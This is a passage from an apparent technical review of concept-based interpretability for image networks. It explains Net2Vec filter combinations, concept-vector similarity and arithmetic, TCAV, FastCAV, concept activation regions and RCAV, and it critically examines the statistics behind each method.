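| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

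The percentages include ties as wins for the weights and do not show the size of the gains. Fong and Vedaldi report large gains for some concepts, up to 0.4 in IoU and 0.5 in accuracy. Even colours improve by up to four times, although one might expect a single early filter to capture them. In conv1, the best single filter for "dog" classifies 48 per cent of the validation images correctly, slightly worse than guessing, and the best filters for cats, cows, horses, chairs and trains also fall below 50 per cent.

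A single filter is a weighted combination in which every other filter has a weight of zero, so the best combination does at least as well as any single filter on the training images. If the learned combination does worse than a single filter on validation images, training either missed better weights or overfitted the training images. This result does not show that the concept belongs to a single filter, although that filter is still the better detector.

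Fong and Vedaldi repeated the comparison on VGG16, GoogLeNet and five self-supervised AlexNets, which had learned from tasks such as tracking objects through video or predicting sounds. Combining filters improved performance by two to four times in networks trained with labels and by five to six times in the self-supervised ones. They take this as a sign that self-supervised networks spread concepts over more filters. But part of the larger ratio may come from low starting scores, since self-supervised networks have few good single-filter object detectors. A detector that goes from 0.02 to 0.10 improves fivefold, while one that goes from 0.10 to 0.30 improves only threefold, even though it gains more and ends up much better.

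### Why some combinations do worse

A lack of training examples explains most of the failures in classification. Of the 133 concepts in conv5 for which the best single filter beats the combination, 103 have at most 20 positive training examples, and all but one have fewer than 100. A classifier on conv5 learns 257 numbers, one weight for each of the 256 filters plus a constant. With only 20 pictures of a rare object, many settings of those numbers will fit, including some that rely on other things in the pictures. Choosing one filter out of 256 is much less prone to this error.

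Some of the segmentation failures also involve concepts with between 10 and 100 training examples, but most involve concepts that cover only a cell or two of the grid. The size weighting gives those cells about half the total weight in the loss, so a small misalignment between the grid and the object changes the result greatly.

Fong and Vedaldi link the growing number of failures in later layers to the coarser grid. This cannot be the full explanation, because AlexNet's conv3, conv4 and conv5 all have 13 × 13 positions, yet the share of failures rises from 16.0 per cent in conv3 to 24.3 per cent in conv5. Single filters match objects better in conv5, which may make them harder for a combination to outperform.

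Applying the weights at one position at a time also limits the method. If a position's patch covers only the lower half of a digit, no set of weights can distinguish a 3 from a 5. Schwalbe and Schels therefore used a window of 3 × 4 positions in their traffic-sign network, with a separate weight for each channel at each of the 12 positions. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (2021) warns that a mismatch between the size of the concept and the area that the weights can use may produce a detector that responds only to texture. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) lists larger windows among several extensions of Net2Vec, along with versions for networks that locate objects. However, a window of 12 positions has 12 times as many weights to learn from the same examples.

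### How many filters a concept needs

To count the filters that matter, Fong and Vedaldi learn a weight for every filter, keep the F filters with the largest absolute weights, and train new weights for those alone. In conv5, average segmentation performance is highest with 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. They tried only a few values of F, mostly doubling each time, so the peak at 16 means only that 16 filters did better than 8 or 32.

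For classification, most categories stop improving at around 50 filters. Scenes are close to their best with about 15, while materials need many more.

In segmentation, the effect of adding filters varies by concept. "Aeroplane" and "sofa" keep improving with more filters. "Bird" and "cow" peak early and then decline slightly, while "tv monitor" declines sharply. "Bottle" and "chair" do best with a single filter, but their scores are low throughout. Fong and Vedaldi attribute this to overfitting and to the images for these two labels coming from more than one source collection.

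The decline after the peak has to come from training, because the larger set of filters includes all the filters in the smaller one. A peak at 8 therefore means that this procedure, with the images available, finds its most reliable detector with 8 filters, not that the network stores a material in 8 filters. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that parts are hard because they are small, and materials because they differ most from the objects that AlexNet was trained to classify. A shortage of images would not explain the low peak for materials, since Broden has far more images per material than per object.

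The figures still support the conclusion that a small fraction of the 256 filters is often enough. Similarly, Schwalbe and Schels could set more than half the weights to zero in their much smaller network without hurting performance whenever training succeeded, and sometimes this improved it. Colours in conv5 are the exception, possibly because a filter that responds to everything red is of little use in a late layer trained to recognise objects, so the remaining colour information is spread thinly over many filters.

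### Filters that serve several concepts

Fong and Vedaldi also measure how many concepts share a filter, by counting the concepts for which each filter is the best choice. About 15 per cent of the filters in conv1 are the best choice for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, and about the same share are the best choice for at least 30 in classification. Many filters in most layers are never the best choice for any concept.

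These counts overstate the sharing, because every concept has a best filter, even when no filter detects it well. In the underlying scores, which Fong and Vedaldi publish, one conv1 filter is the best choice for 25 concepts. Its IoU is 0.25 for "aquarium" and 0.21 for "swimming pool", so it probably responds to blue-green areas. But it is also the best filter for "tank", with an IoU of 0.0001, and for "base", where the IoU rounds to zero. Only 7 of its 25 concepts score above 0.04, the level that Bau and colleagues require before naming a filter after a concept.

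Better evidence comes from a stricter test, in which thirteen filters in conv5 have an IoU above 0.15 for more than one concept on both training and validation images. Filter 66 scores 0.21 for horses, 0.21 for sheep and 0.20 for cows, and its strongest responses fall on the animals' bodies. Filter 109 scores 0.19 for dogs and 0.17 for cats. Filter 206 responds to aqueducts and viaducts, which look much alike.

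Fong and Vedaldi suggest that such filters respond to a consistent visual pattern that Broden has no label for, such as the torso of a farm animal. The legs of wooden stools in Network Dissection pose the same problem. A filter for farm animal torsos would detect a single pattern, something between "torso" and "cow", rather than a mixture of three concepts. A combination could use it for all three animals and rely on other filters to tell them apart. Their scoring also makes sharing easier to find, because images with horses seldom contain sheep that could lower a filter's score for "horse".

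### What the size of a weight means

A filter that works well alone usually gets a large weight in the combination. For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi set negative weights to zero and correlate the weights with the filters' individual IoU scores. The correlation is significant (p < 0.01) for 47 per cent of the segmentation concepts in conv1, 69 per cent in conv2 and between 79 and 82 per cent in the three later layers.

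A statistically significant correlation can still be weak here. With 256 filters, a correlation of only 0.16 reaches p = 0.01 but accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in the weights. Their version of AlexNet has 64 filters in conv1, so a correlation there has to be about twice as strong to reach the same significance level. The smaller number of filters may by itself account for some of the difference between conv1 and the later layers.

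Fong and Vedaldi propose two ways to measure how much one filter contributes to a concept: its share of the total absolute weight, or its own IoU divided by the IoU of the combination. In the toy layer, the two measures disagree about the carpet filter:

| Filter | Weight | Share of absolute weight | Filter's IoU divided by the combination's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 25% | 0.40 |
| Muzzle | 1 | 25% | 0.50 |
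| Carpet | −2 | 50% | 0 |

The carpet filter contributes the most by weight but nothing by IoU, because it never responds to the dog. Both results are correct. The filter helps by ruling out false matches, and scoring filters one at a time misses this. Setting negative weights to zero before the correlation also leaves out such filters.

### Looking beyond the strongest examples

Researchers often illustrate a filter with the images that activate it most. This can make a filter look better than it is, as the random directions in the previous section showed, but it can also make a filter look worse. Filter 96 is the best conv5 filter for "train", but the first picture of a train ranks 27th among the images that activate it most. A person who saw only the top ten would not guess that the filter had anything to do with trains. For the learned combination of filters, most of the top images show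 trains or things that look rather like them, including some buses and a washing machine.

For this reason, Fong and Vedaldi compute a separate IoU for every image that contains the concept. With the best single filter, many images score 0, often because no position passes the cut-off. They rank the images that score above 0, divide them into ten equal groups and show an automatically chosen example from each. For dogs and aeroplanes, the masks from the learned weights are recognisable in most examples, even near the bottom of the ranking, while the single-filter masks make sense only near the top.

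This is a fairer test than showing only the best cases, because nobody picks the images and weak results are included. However, it still leaves out images with a score of 0. The single filter has many of these, so the pictures make it look somewhat better than it is.

### Similar concepts, similar weights

Once every concept has a list of weights for the same filters, researchers can compare concepts by comparing the lists. Fong and Vedaldi borrow this idea from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar lists. They scale each concept's list of weights, its concept vector, to length 1 and measure the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

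The nearest neighbours in conv5 depend on which task produced the weights:

| Concept | Nearest by segmentation weights | Nearest by classification weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | cat 0.81, horse 0.73, muzzle 0.73 | muzzle 0.73, paw 0.65, tail 0.52 |
| House | building 0.77, henhouse 0.62, balcony 0.56 | path 0.56, dacha 0.54, hovel 0.54 |
| Wheel | bicycle 0.86, motorbike 0.66, carriage 0.54 | headlight 0.66, car 0.53, bicycle 0.52 |
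| Bedroom | no masks | headboard 0.90, bed 0.85, pillow 0.84 |

Segmentation weights tend to group things that look alike, while classification weights tend to group things found in the same picture. The second tendency also shows in a plot of the classification weights, where cats and dogs, which are often indoors, lie apart from sheep, cows and horses, and birds lie near aeroplanes.

The labels probably produce part of this pattern. Nearly every image with a headboard shows a bedroom, so the two classifiers train on much the same positive images and end up with similar weights, whatever the network has learned about furniture. The segmentation images for "dog" and "cat" are mostly different, so the similarity of 0.81 between their weight vectors is better evidence that the same filters respond to both animals. But neither vector was trained with the other animal as a negative example, and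 the two might well be further apart if cats had been among the negative examples for "dog".

Small differences in cosine mean little. The toy weights (1, 1, −2) and (1, 3, −1) pick out exactly the same dogs, yet their cosine is 6/√66 ≈ 0.74, about the same as the cosine between dog and horse in conv5. A real layer has many more filters and images to constrain the weights, but different runs still gave different vectors for one concept, which suggests that the problem remains.

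### Adding and subtracting concepts

Word embeddings became well known for sums such as "king − man + woman", which gives a vector close to "queen". Fong and Vedaldi tried the same with concept vectors from the segmentation task in conv5:

| Sum | Nearest concepts and their cosines |
|---|---|
| grass + blue − green | sky 0.17, patio 0.10, greenhouse 0.10, purple 0.09, water 0.09 |
| grass − green | earth 0.22, path 0.21, brown 0.18, sand 0.16, patio 0.15 |
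| tree − wood | plant 0.36, flower 0.29, brush 0.29, bush 0.28, green 0.25 |
| person − torso | foot 0.12, hand 0.10, grass 0.09, mountain pass 0.09, backpack 0.09 |

The answers are sensible, but the similarities are very low. A cosine of 0.17 means an angle of about 80 degrees, so "grass + blue − green" is nearly at right angles to "sky". Cosines between random directions in a 256-dimensional space have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√256, or about 0.06, so the closest of 682 random directions to any given vector would typically have a cosine of about 0.2. Real concept vectors are not random, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a cosine of 0.17 would be unremarkable by itself.

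The order of the answers is more informative. "Sky" ranks first among hundreds of concepts, well ahead of "patio", as one would hope. The list does not include "grass" or "blue", although the sum must be close to at least one of the vectors that form it. If the three vectors were mutually orthogonal, the sum would have a cosine of 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 with both "grass" and "blue", more than three times its similarity to "sky".

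A simpler explanation for this result is that "blue" may already be close to "sky" before anyone adds grass or subtracts green. Much of the blue in outdoor photographs is sky, and when Fong and Vedaldi sorted the concept vectors into 50 groups, "blue" and "sky" fell into the same one. To show that the arithmetic matters, a researcher would need to compare the neighbours of the sum with those of "blue" alone. They would also need to count how often such sums work over a large set chosen in advance, whereas *Net2Vec* gives four examples and no such count.

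These examples suggest that related concepts share some of their weights, and that subtracting a colour can remove part of what two concepts have in common. They give no evidence that the network builds "sky" or "tree" by adding up simpler concepts. Later work sometimes draws stronger conclusions from them than they support. For instance, Mikriukov and colleagues cite *Net2Vec* for "tree ≈ wood + green" as an example of how networks express concepts through other concepts. In the published list, "green" is only the fifth match for "tree − wood", with a cosine of 0.25.

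### Comparing networks through their concepts

Fong and Vedaldi compare two networks by the relations between their concepts. They cannot compare the weights one by one, because filter 66 in one network does not correspond to filter 66 in another, and the layers may have different numbers of filters. For each network, they compute a table of the cosines between all pairs of concepts. If the rows of a matrix W are the concept vectors, scaled to length 1, the table is WWᵀ. It has one row and one column per concept, so its size does not depend on the number of filters, and renumbering the filters does not change it. The distance between two networks is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries in their tables.

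They apply this to 501 concepts and 11 networks, with separate vectors for segmentation and classification. They also include two language sources, WordNet (a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings) and Word2Vec (word embeddings they trained on Wikipedia text). The classification vectors are closer to both language sources than the segmentation vectors are. The networks trained using tracking and sound have classification vectors quite unlike those of the other networks.

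The closeness to language could come from what the networks learned, but the labels may also contribute. Things that appear together in photographs, such as beds and pillows, also appear together in text, and image-level labels record which things share a photograph. All the networks use the same Broden labels, so their tables would probably agree to some extent even if their filters worked quite differently. One could test this by making a table directly from how often the labels occur together and seeing how much of the agreement it reproduces.

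Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, compare how concept vectors respond to images. They use image labels to fit a vector for the same concept in each of two layers. For each of 200 test photographs, they then compute the cosine between each concept vector and its layer's average patch vector. If the two series of cosines rise and fall together, the layers arrange the photographs similarly with respect to that concept. This method works even if the two vectors have different numbers of components, and it tests them on photographs instead of the artificial images used for fitting, which are cut-out image patches on random noise. In three object detectors of different designs, they found similar concepts at similar relative depths, regardless of how many layers each network had.

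## Directions learned from image labels

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed a method that finds a direction for a concept from photographs of it, without masks. They call this direction a concept activation vector (CAV). The second step, Testing with CAVs (TCAV), uses the CAV to estimate whether the concept affects the network's score for a class, such as whether stripes raise the score for "zebra".

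### From two sets of images to a vector

The steps for finding a CAV are:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
4. Take the classifier's weights v, scaled to length 1, as the CAV.

The classifier computes v·a + b for the activations a and labels the input "striped" if the result is above 0. The points where the result is 0 form a flat boundary. For any two points a₁ and a₂ on it, v·(a₁ − a₂) = 0, so v is at right angles to the boundary and is called its normal. Moving along v raises the classifier's output fastest.

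Kim and colleagues' method works much like Net2Vec's classifier for image labels, but it does not need a prepared dataset. For the class "dumbbell", they collected 30 pictures per concept from a search engine and found that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tried. Earlier visualisations had also suggested that arms mattered, because the network's image of a dumbbell included an arm holding it.

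The random images affect the result as much as the concept images do. appliedAI TransferLab's *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, a summary of the method, gives the example of a "male" CAV that actually represents people in suits because the non-concept images were badly chosen. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that CAVs can depend strongly on the choice of non-concept images, and uses this dependence to attack the method.

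Kim and colleagues sometimes replace the random images with images of related concepts, such as dots and meshes when the concept is stripes. The result, which they call a relative CAV, separates stripes from other textures, so it can differ considerably from a CAV that separates stripes from photographs in general.

### Flattened and pooled activations

A convolutional layer produces a grid of patch vectors, but the classifier needs one list of numbers per image. Kim and colleagues flatten the grid by joining all the patch vectors into one long list, so the classifier learns a separate weight for each channel at each position. Net2Vec instead pools the grid by averaging each channel over all positions, which leaves one weight per channel.

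| Layer | Weights after flattening | Weights after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Toy layer | 12 | 3 |
| AlexNet conv5 | 43,264 | 256 |
| ResNet50, last convolutional layer | 100,352 | 2,048 |

In the toy layer, both dogs have fur at position 1 and a muzzle at position 2. A flattened classifier can separate them from an empty lawn with a weight of 1 for fur at position 1, a weight of 1 for muzzle at position 2 and zeros elsewhere. If either dog moved to positions 3 and 4, its score would be 0, the same as the lawn's. The pooled weights (1, 1, 0) give the dog the same score wherever it is.

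Only the pooled CAV is a direction in filter space, the K-dimensional space of patch vectors. It has one list of K weights, so a researcher can use it as an extra filter at every position. A flattened CAV has a different list at each position, so it gives no single direction for "dog". Averaging the lists would produce one, but the classifier was not trained to use that direction, and it might detect dogs poorly. Pooling amounts to giving each channel the same weight at every position. This loses information needed to detect some concepts, such as those that depend on layout.

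Flattening also makes it easy to fit the training images by chance. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained classifiers on flattened activations from a late ResNet50 layer, using 50 images with each concept and 50 without. The classifiers separated the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts, but their average accuracy on new images was 81 per cent. When there are more weights than images, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Pooling reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because it leaves 2,048 weights for only 100 images. Still, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that classifiers that ignore position generally captured the intended concepts better.

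A classifier trained to find a concept direction should at least be accurate on new images, although it can achieve this by using things that accompany the concept rather than the concept itself. Kim and colleagues measured this accuracy in each layer. Colours were easy to detect throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and people rose in later layers.

### Concept sensitivity

A CAV with high accuracy shows that the concept can be read from a layer. Kim and colleagues test whether the network's answer depends on that direction by moving the activations slightly along it and observing the class score.

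Let h(a) be the score that the remaining layers compute for a class from the activations a. They use the score before the network converts it into a probability. Moving the activations by a small amount ε along v changes each activation a_i by εv_i, so the score changes by about

ε(v₁ ∂h/∂a₁ + v₂ ∂h/∂a₂ + …).

Dividing by ε and letting it shrink to zero gives the directional derivative, which Kim and colleagues call the conceptual sensitivity of image x:

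S(x) = ∇h(a)·v.

The gradient ∇h(a) gives how much the score changes with each activation. If S(x) is positive, a small step towards the concept raises the class score for this image. With a pooled CAV, one can take this step by adding the same K weights at every position.

If the toy network's score for "dog" is 4 times the average fur response, its gradient with respect to the three channel averages is (4, 0, 0). The muzzle direction (0, 1, 0) then has a sensitivity of 0, while (1, 1, 0)/√2 has a sensitivity of 4/√2 ≈ 2.8. Both directions separate the two dog images from the lawn perfectly, so the measured sensitivity depends on which one the classifier learned. The normal that best separates the images may also differ from the direction in which adding a dog moves the activations.

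### The TCAV score

The TCAV score for a class is the share of its images with a positive sensitivity. Suppose five zebra images have sensitivities to "striped" of 0.2, 0.01, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.05. Four of the five are positive, so the score is 0.8.

The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, not their sizes. If the third sensitivity were −10 instead of −0.1, the score would still be 0.8, although the average sensitivity would fall from 0.092 to −1.888. If the second changed from 0.01 to −0.01, the score would drop to 0.6, although the average would barely change. A score of 1 means that a step towards stripes raises the zebra score for every image, possibly by a negligible amount.

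Kim and colleagues point out that one could use the magnitudes instead. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) defines such a version, the average sensitivity over the class. This fixes the problem of the tiny values, but a few images with very large sensitivities can dominate the average.

The TCAV score also becomes uninformative close to the output. If the remaining layers only take a weighted sum, the gradient is the same for every image, which makes the sensitivity the same too, so the score must be 0 or 1. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, use this to explain why their version of the score becomes more extreme in later layers. A rise in TCAV scores towards the output is therefore weak evidence that a concept becomes more important there.

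### Testing for significance

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even if both are random. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new set of random images each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value they expect if the concept has no consistent effect, and halve the significance threshold to allow for multiple tests. In one GoogLeNet layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test.

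With 500 runs, the test can detect very small effects. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, the standard error of their average is 0.1/√500 ≈ 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 would easily be statistically significant, even though the effect is too small to be important.

Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that the concept images have anything in common. If the concept set is 50 arbitrary photographs, their average activations will still differ a little from those of other photographs by chance. Every run uses the same 50 photographs, so all the CAVs will lean in the same direction, and their TCAV scores may well agree on a value far from 0.5.

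A better baseline is the scores that random CAVs produce. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* uses a t-test to compare the scores for concept images with those for random images. If random images often produce a score of 0.8, then a score of 0.8 for "striped" is unremarkable, even if it is consistent.

### An experiment with captions

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture. They trained four networks on versions with different amounts of noise in the captions. With no noise, every cab had the caption "cab". At 30 per cent noise, each caption had a 30 per cent chance of being replaced with a random word. A network could learn to recognise the picture, the caption or both.

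They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. If a network still did well, it must have learned to use the picture. To learn the CAV for the picture, they used images of the class. For the caption's CAV, they used images in which they kept the word and shuffled all other pixels.

The TCAV scores were consistent with the networks' accuracy on images without captions for both cabs and cucumbers. For cabs, the networks did well at every noise level, and the TCAV score was higher for the picture than for the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy rose with the noise level, and so did the TCAV score for the picture.

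This is good evidence that TCAV can detect a large difference between two cues. But the test without captions shows only whether the picture alone is enough, so a network that does well on it may still use the caption when there is one. The experiment also compares only two very different concepts, so it provides little evidence about whether TCAV can separate concepts that usually appear together.

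Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that uses photographs of the retina to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (no disease) to 4. For grade 4, the signs that doctors look for had high TCAV scores and an unrelated sign had a low one. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 also had a fairly high score.

The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the TCAV results suggest that its response to these aneurysms might explain the errors. One could test this by altering the aneurysms in the photographs and checking whether the predicted grade changes. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would want to tell the network to give the aneurysms less importance at grade 1.

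### Difference of means and FastCAV

Training hundreds of classifiers on 100,000 activations each is slow. A much cheaper way to find a CAV is to subtract the average activations of the random images, μ_r, from those of the concept images, μ_c. This is the difference of means. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, instead subtract the average over all the images, μ_all. If there are n_c concept images and n_r random ones, then

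μ_c − μ_all = μ_c − (n_c μ_c + n_r μ_r)/(n_c + n_r) = [n_r/(n_c + n_r)] (μ_c − μ_r).

The two vectors differ only in length, so they are the same direction.

The original method uses a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that FastCAV gives the same direction under strong assumptions. The two sets of images must be the same size, and their activations must be normally distributed and uncorrelated, with equal variance in every direction. There must also be enough dimensions that nearly all the images help determine the SVM's boundary. Real activations are correlated, so the match is only approximate.

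They tested both methods with 60 Broden images per concept and 60 random ImageNet images, using 30 different random sets. Across seven networks, the average cosine between the two kinds of CAV ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, an angle of about 26 to 36 degrees. In ResNet50, FastCAV classified 89 per cent of images correctly and the SVM 87 per cent. The average cosine between CAVs for the same concept with different random sets was 0.82 for FastCAV and 0.40 for the SVM. FastCAV's advantage comes partly from the training procedure they chose for the SVM, which is also partly random.

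Schmalwasser and colleagues report that FastCAV was 46 times faster on average and up to 64 times faster, though the times they list for ResNet50, 1.1 and 135.4 seconds, give an even larger ratio. This speed let them compute CAVs for textures after every round of ResNet50's training, against 100 random sets each time. The CAVs' accuracy jumped at the same points in training as the network's. Among the textures, "wave" ranked first at the end of the first of the network's four blocks but 32nd by the last block.

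### Concepts without a flat boundary

A CAV can fail even if the layer represents the concept clearly. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give the example of a network that recognises tigers, zebras, lions and cows. To classify them correctly, the network has to make the four classes linearly separable in its last hidden layer, but it can do this without putting the tigers and zebras on one side of a hyperplane and the lions and cows on the other.

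Suppose the layer has two dimensions, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one class from the other three, but no straight line can separate tigers and zebras from lions and cows.

Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept by a region, which can consist of several separate clusters. They use a kernel, a function κ(a, a′) that is large when two points are close together. For a point a, they compare its average closeness to the concept images with its average closeness to the images without the concept:

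ρ(a) = average of κ(a, concept image) − average of κ(a, other image).

Where ρ is positive, concept images are more densely packed than other images. In practice, an SVM with such a kernel is trained to draw the region's border, because this needs fewer comparisons. The regions detected concepts in new examples substantially better than CAVs did on handwritten digits, heartbeats and photographs of birds, especially in later layers.

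A region has no single direction, so there is no directional derivative. Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the TCAV score with the TCAR score, the share of a class's images that lie inside the region. Unlike the TCAV score, it measures how often the concept is present, not whether the class score depends on it. If a network detected stripes on every zebra but did not use them to compute the zebra score, the TCAR score for stripes would still be 1.

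This matters for how they compare the two scores. They correlate each score with the true share of images in a class that show the concept:

| Dataset | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAR estimates this share directly, so it should do better in this comparison. The table shows that TCAV is a poor measure of how common a concept is, but it doesn't show that TCAV is wrong about sensitivity. For recovering directions, the regions are mainly useful because they can reveal that a layer contains a concept that no single direction captures.

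### Finite steps in place of gradients

A gradient describes only the effect of an infinitely small step. Suppose a later unit outputs max(0, m − 1), where m measures how far the activations lie along the CAV. At m = 0.8 the gradient is 0, but increasing m by 1 raises the output to 0.8. To capture such effects, Pfau and colleagues developed Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), which takes a step of fixed length, usually 10, along the CAV and measures the change in the predicted probability of the class.

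They tested RCAV on photographs of lymph tissue. Before training a network to detect cancer, they raised the contrast of the cancerous tissue so that the network could use contrast as a cue. They then measured each test image's true sensitivity by altering its contrast by 3 per cent and recording how much the prediction changed. RCAV put 92 per cent of image pairs in the right order, while TCAV sensitivities ordered 45 per cent correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

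That comparison comes from the layer where TCAV did worst. In three other layers, TCAV ordered 68 to 70 per cent of the pairs correctly and RCAV 83 to 91 per cent. The finite step seems to explain only part of the gain, because RCAV still reached 81 per cent with a step of 0.1, a hundredth of the usual length. The TCAV measure used in the comparison may be another reason. Pfau and colleagues describe it as a cosine similarity, which discards the gradient's length, so an image with a steep gradient looks no more sensitive than one with a shallow gradient.

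On clothing images with artificial textures, RCAV ordered only 64 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 53 per cent for TCAV. Changing the texture moved the activations of different images in different directions, so no single vector could describe the change well.

RCAV also replaces the t-test with a permutation test, which directly measures the scores that meaningless labels produce. Pfau and colleagues shuffle the concept labels among the images, train a CAV on the shuffled labels and compute its score. The p-value is the share of shuffled CAVs whose scores are at least as far from neutral as the real CAV's score.

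The test for false positives used two pairs that seemed unrelated, textures with the great white shark and colours with the apron. TCAV found a significant effect in every case. RCAV found a significant effect in 13 per cent of cases for textures and 5 per cent for colours, and in none after correcting for multiple tests. For the shark, combining TCAV's sensitivities with the permutation test lowered the false positive rate from 100 to 60 per cent, while combining RCAV's finite steps with the t-test gave a rate of 93 per cent. The choice of test therefore matters a lot, but it doesn't fully explain the difference between the methods. It isn't certain that the network ignores texture in sharks or colour in aprons, so some of the false positives may be real effects.

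### How CAVs vary with the random images

Two researchers who use the same network and the same striped images can still get different CAVs if they draw different random images. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, analyse how this variation shrinks as the number of random images, N, grows. They keep the concept images fixed, since these are usually scarce, and fit the CAV by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

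Their main theorem concerns the difference between the fitted CAV, β_N, and the vector β_∞ that it approaches as N grows:

√N (β_N − β_∞) → N(0, Σ).

When the number of random images N is large, the error of the concept activation vector (CAV) is approximately normally distributed with covariance Σ/N. Under a further technical condition, the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, so doubling the number of random images halves it. An image's sensitivity is the dot product of the CAV with a fixed gradient g, so its variance falls at the same rate, as gᵀΣg/N.

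The theorem has four assumptions. Random images must lie on all sides of the concept images' average in activation space, and very large activations must be rare enough. The classifier's constant must adjust in a regular way as the imbalance between the two sets grows. The theorem also assumes that the CAV converges to some β_∞, so it gives the speed of convergence and the shape of the errors but does not prove convergence.

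TCAV scores behave differently because they depend only on the sign of each image's sensitivity. If an image's sensitivity tends to 0, small errors in the CAV keep flipping its sign however large N becomes. Wenkmann and Garreau call such images borderline points and argue that these points stop the variance of the TCAV score from falling to zero.

For images that are merely close to the border, the sign of the sensitivity would eventually settle, but this can take a very large N. If an image's sensitivity tends to 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√N, the sign is positive in 58 per cent of runs with 100 random images and in 98 per cent with 10,000. A variance that seems to level off may therefore still be falling slowly.

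Wenkmann and Garreau tested this on ResNet-50 with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted". They varied N from 10 to 300, computed 50 CAVs at each value and repeated the procedure ten times. They then fitted curves of the form a/N + b to the variances. The values below follow from their curves for one of the two layers:

| Method | CAV variance, N = 10 | CAV variance, N = 300 | Standard deviation of TCAV score, N = 10 | Standard deviation of TCAV score, N = 300 |
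|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.073 | 0.038 |
| Linear SVM | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.069 | 0.056 |
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.035 | 0.068 | 0.022 |

If the variance were exactly proportional to 1/N, it would fall by a factor of 30. It falls by a factor of 21 for the difference of means, about 7 for logistic regression and only 1.6 for the SVM, which is the default in the original TCAV code. Wenkmann and Garreau's curve for the SVM hardly supports their conclusion that all the methods approximately follow the 1/N rule. The cause may be randomness in how the SVM is trained, which drawing more images would not remove.

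For a stable CAV, they recommend using the difference of means with as many random images as possible. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the random images among several runs and averaging the scores, because averaging s independent runs divides the variance by s.

For logistic regression, averaging the TCAV scores from many small runs gives a more stable result than one large run with the same total number of random images. On the logistic regression curve, the score from a single run with 300 random images has a standard deviation of 0.038. The score from a run with 10 images has a standard deviation of 0.073, so the average of thirty such runs has a standard deviation of 0.073/√30 ≈ 0.013.

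Dividing the images makes each CAV noisier, which pulls the score towards 0.5. If an image's true sensitivity is 0.05 and the CAV's noise gives the measured sensitivity a standard deviation of 0.05, the measured value is positive in only 84 per cent of runs. Averaging more runs makes the result more stable, but the average for this image approaches 0.84 instead of 1.

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) therefore challenge the advice to divide the images. They use all of them for one CAV and replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth one, in which each image contributes Φ(αS). Here S is the image's sensitivity and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function. The contribution is close to 1 for large positive sensitivities, close to 0 for large negative ones and 1/2 at zero. A larger α makes the transition sharper, and a very large α recovers the ordinary TCAV score.

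With α = 10, the five zebra images contribute 0.98, 0.54, 0.16, 1.00 and 0.69, so the score is 0.67. If the second sensitivity changes from 0.01 to −0.01, the score falls only to 0.66, whereas the ordinary score falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

The result depends on α, and Schnoor and colleagues derive two values for it by assuming normally distributed errors. With the first value, a single CAV gives the same average as the divided runs, with no more variance. With the second, each image's contribution is the probability that its true sensitivity is positive. Dividing the images therefore remains reasonable when counting signs, but a smooth score makes better use of a single, more accurate CAV.

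## The direction that reads a concept and the direction that writes it

Kim and colleagues use one CAV both to detect a concept and, in TCAV, to test whether the class score depends on it. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, argue that these two tasks need separate directions. Projecting a patch vector onto the decoding direction measures how strongly the concept is present. The patch vector moves along the encoding direction when the concept becomes stronger.

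### A concept and a distractor

The distinction comes from brain imaging. Haufe and colleagues (2014) warned that a linear classifier's weights reflect unrelated activity in the recordings as well as the signal of interest. Kindermans and colleagues (2017) took the idea to neural networks, and Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, took it to CAVs. The model behind all this work is

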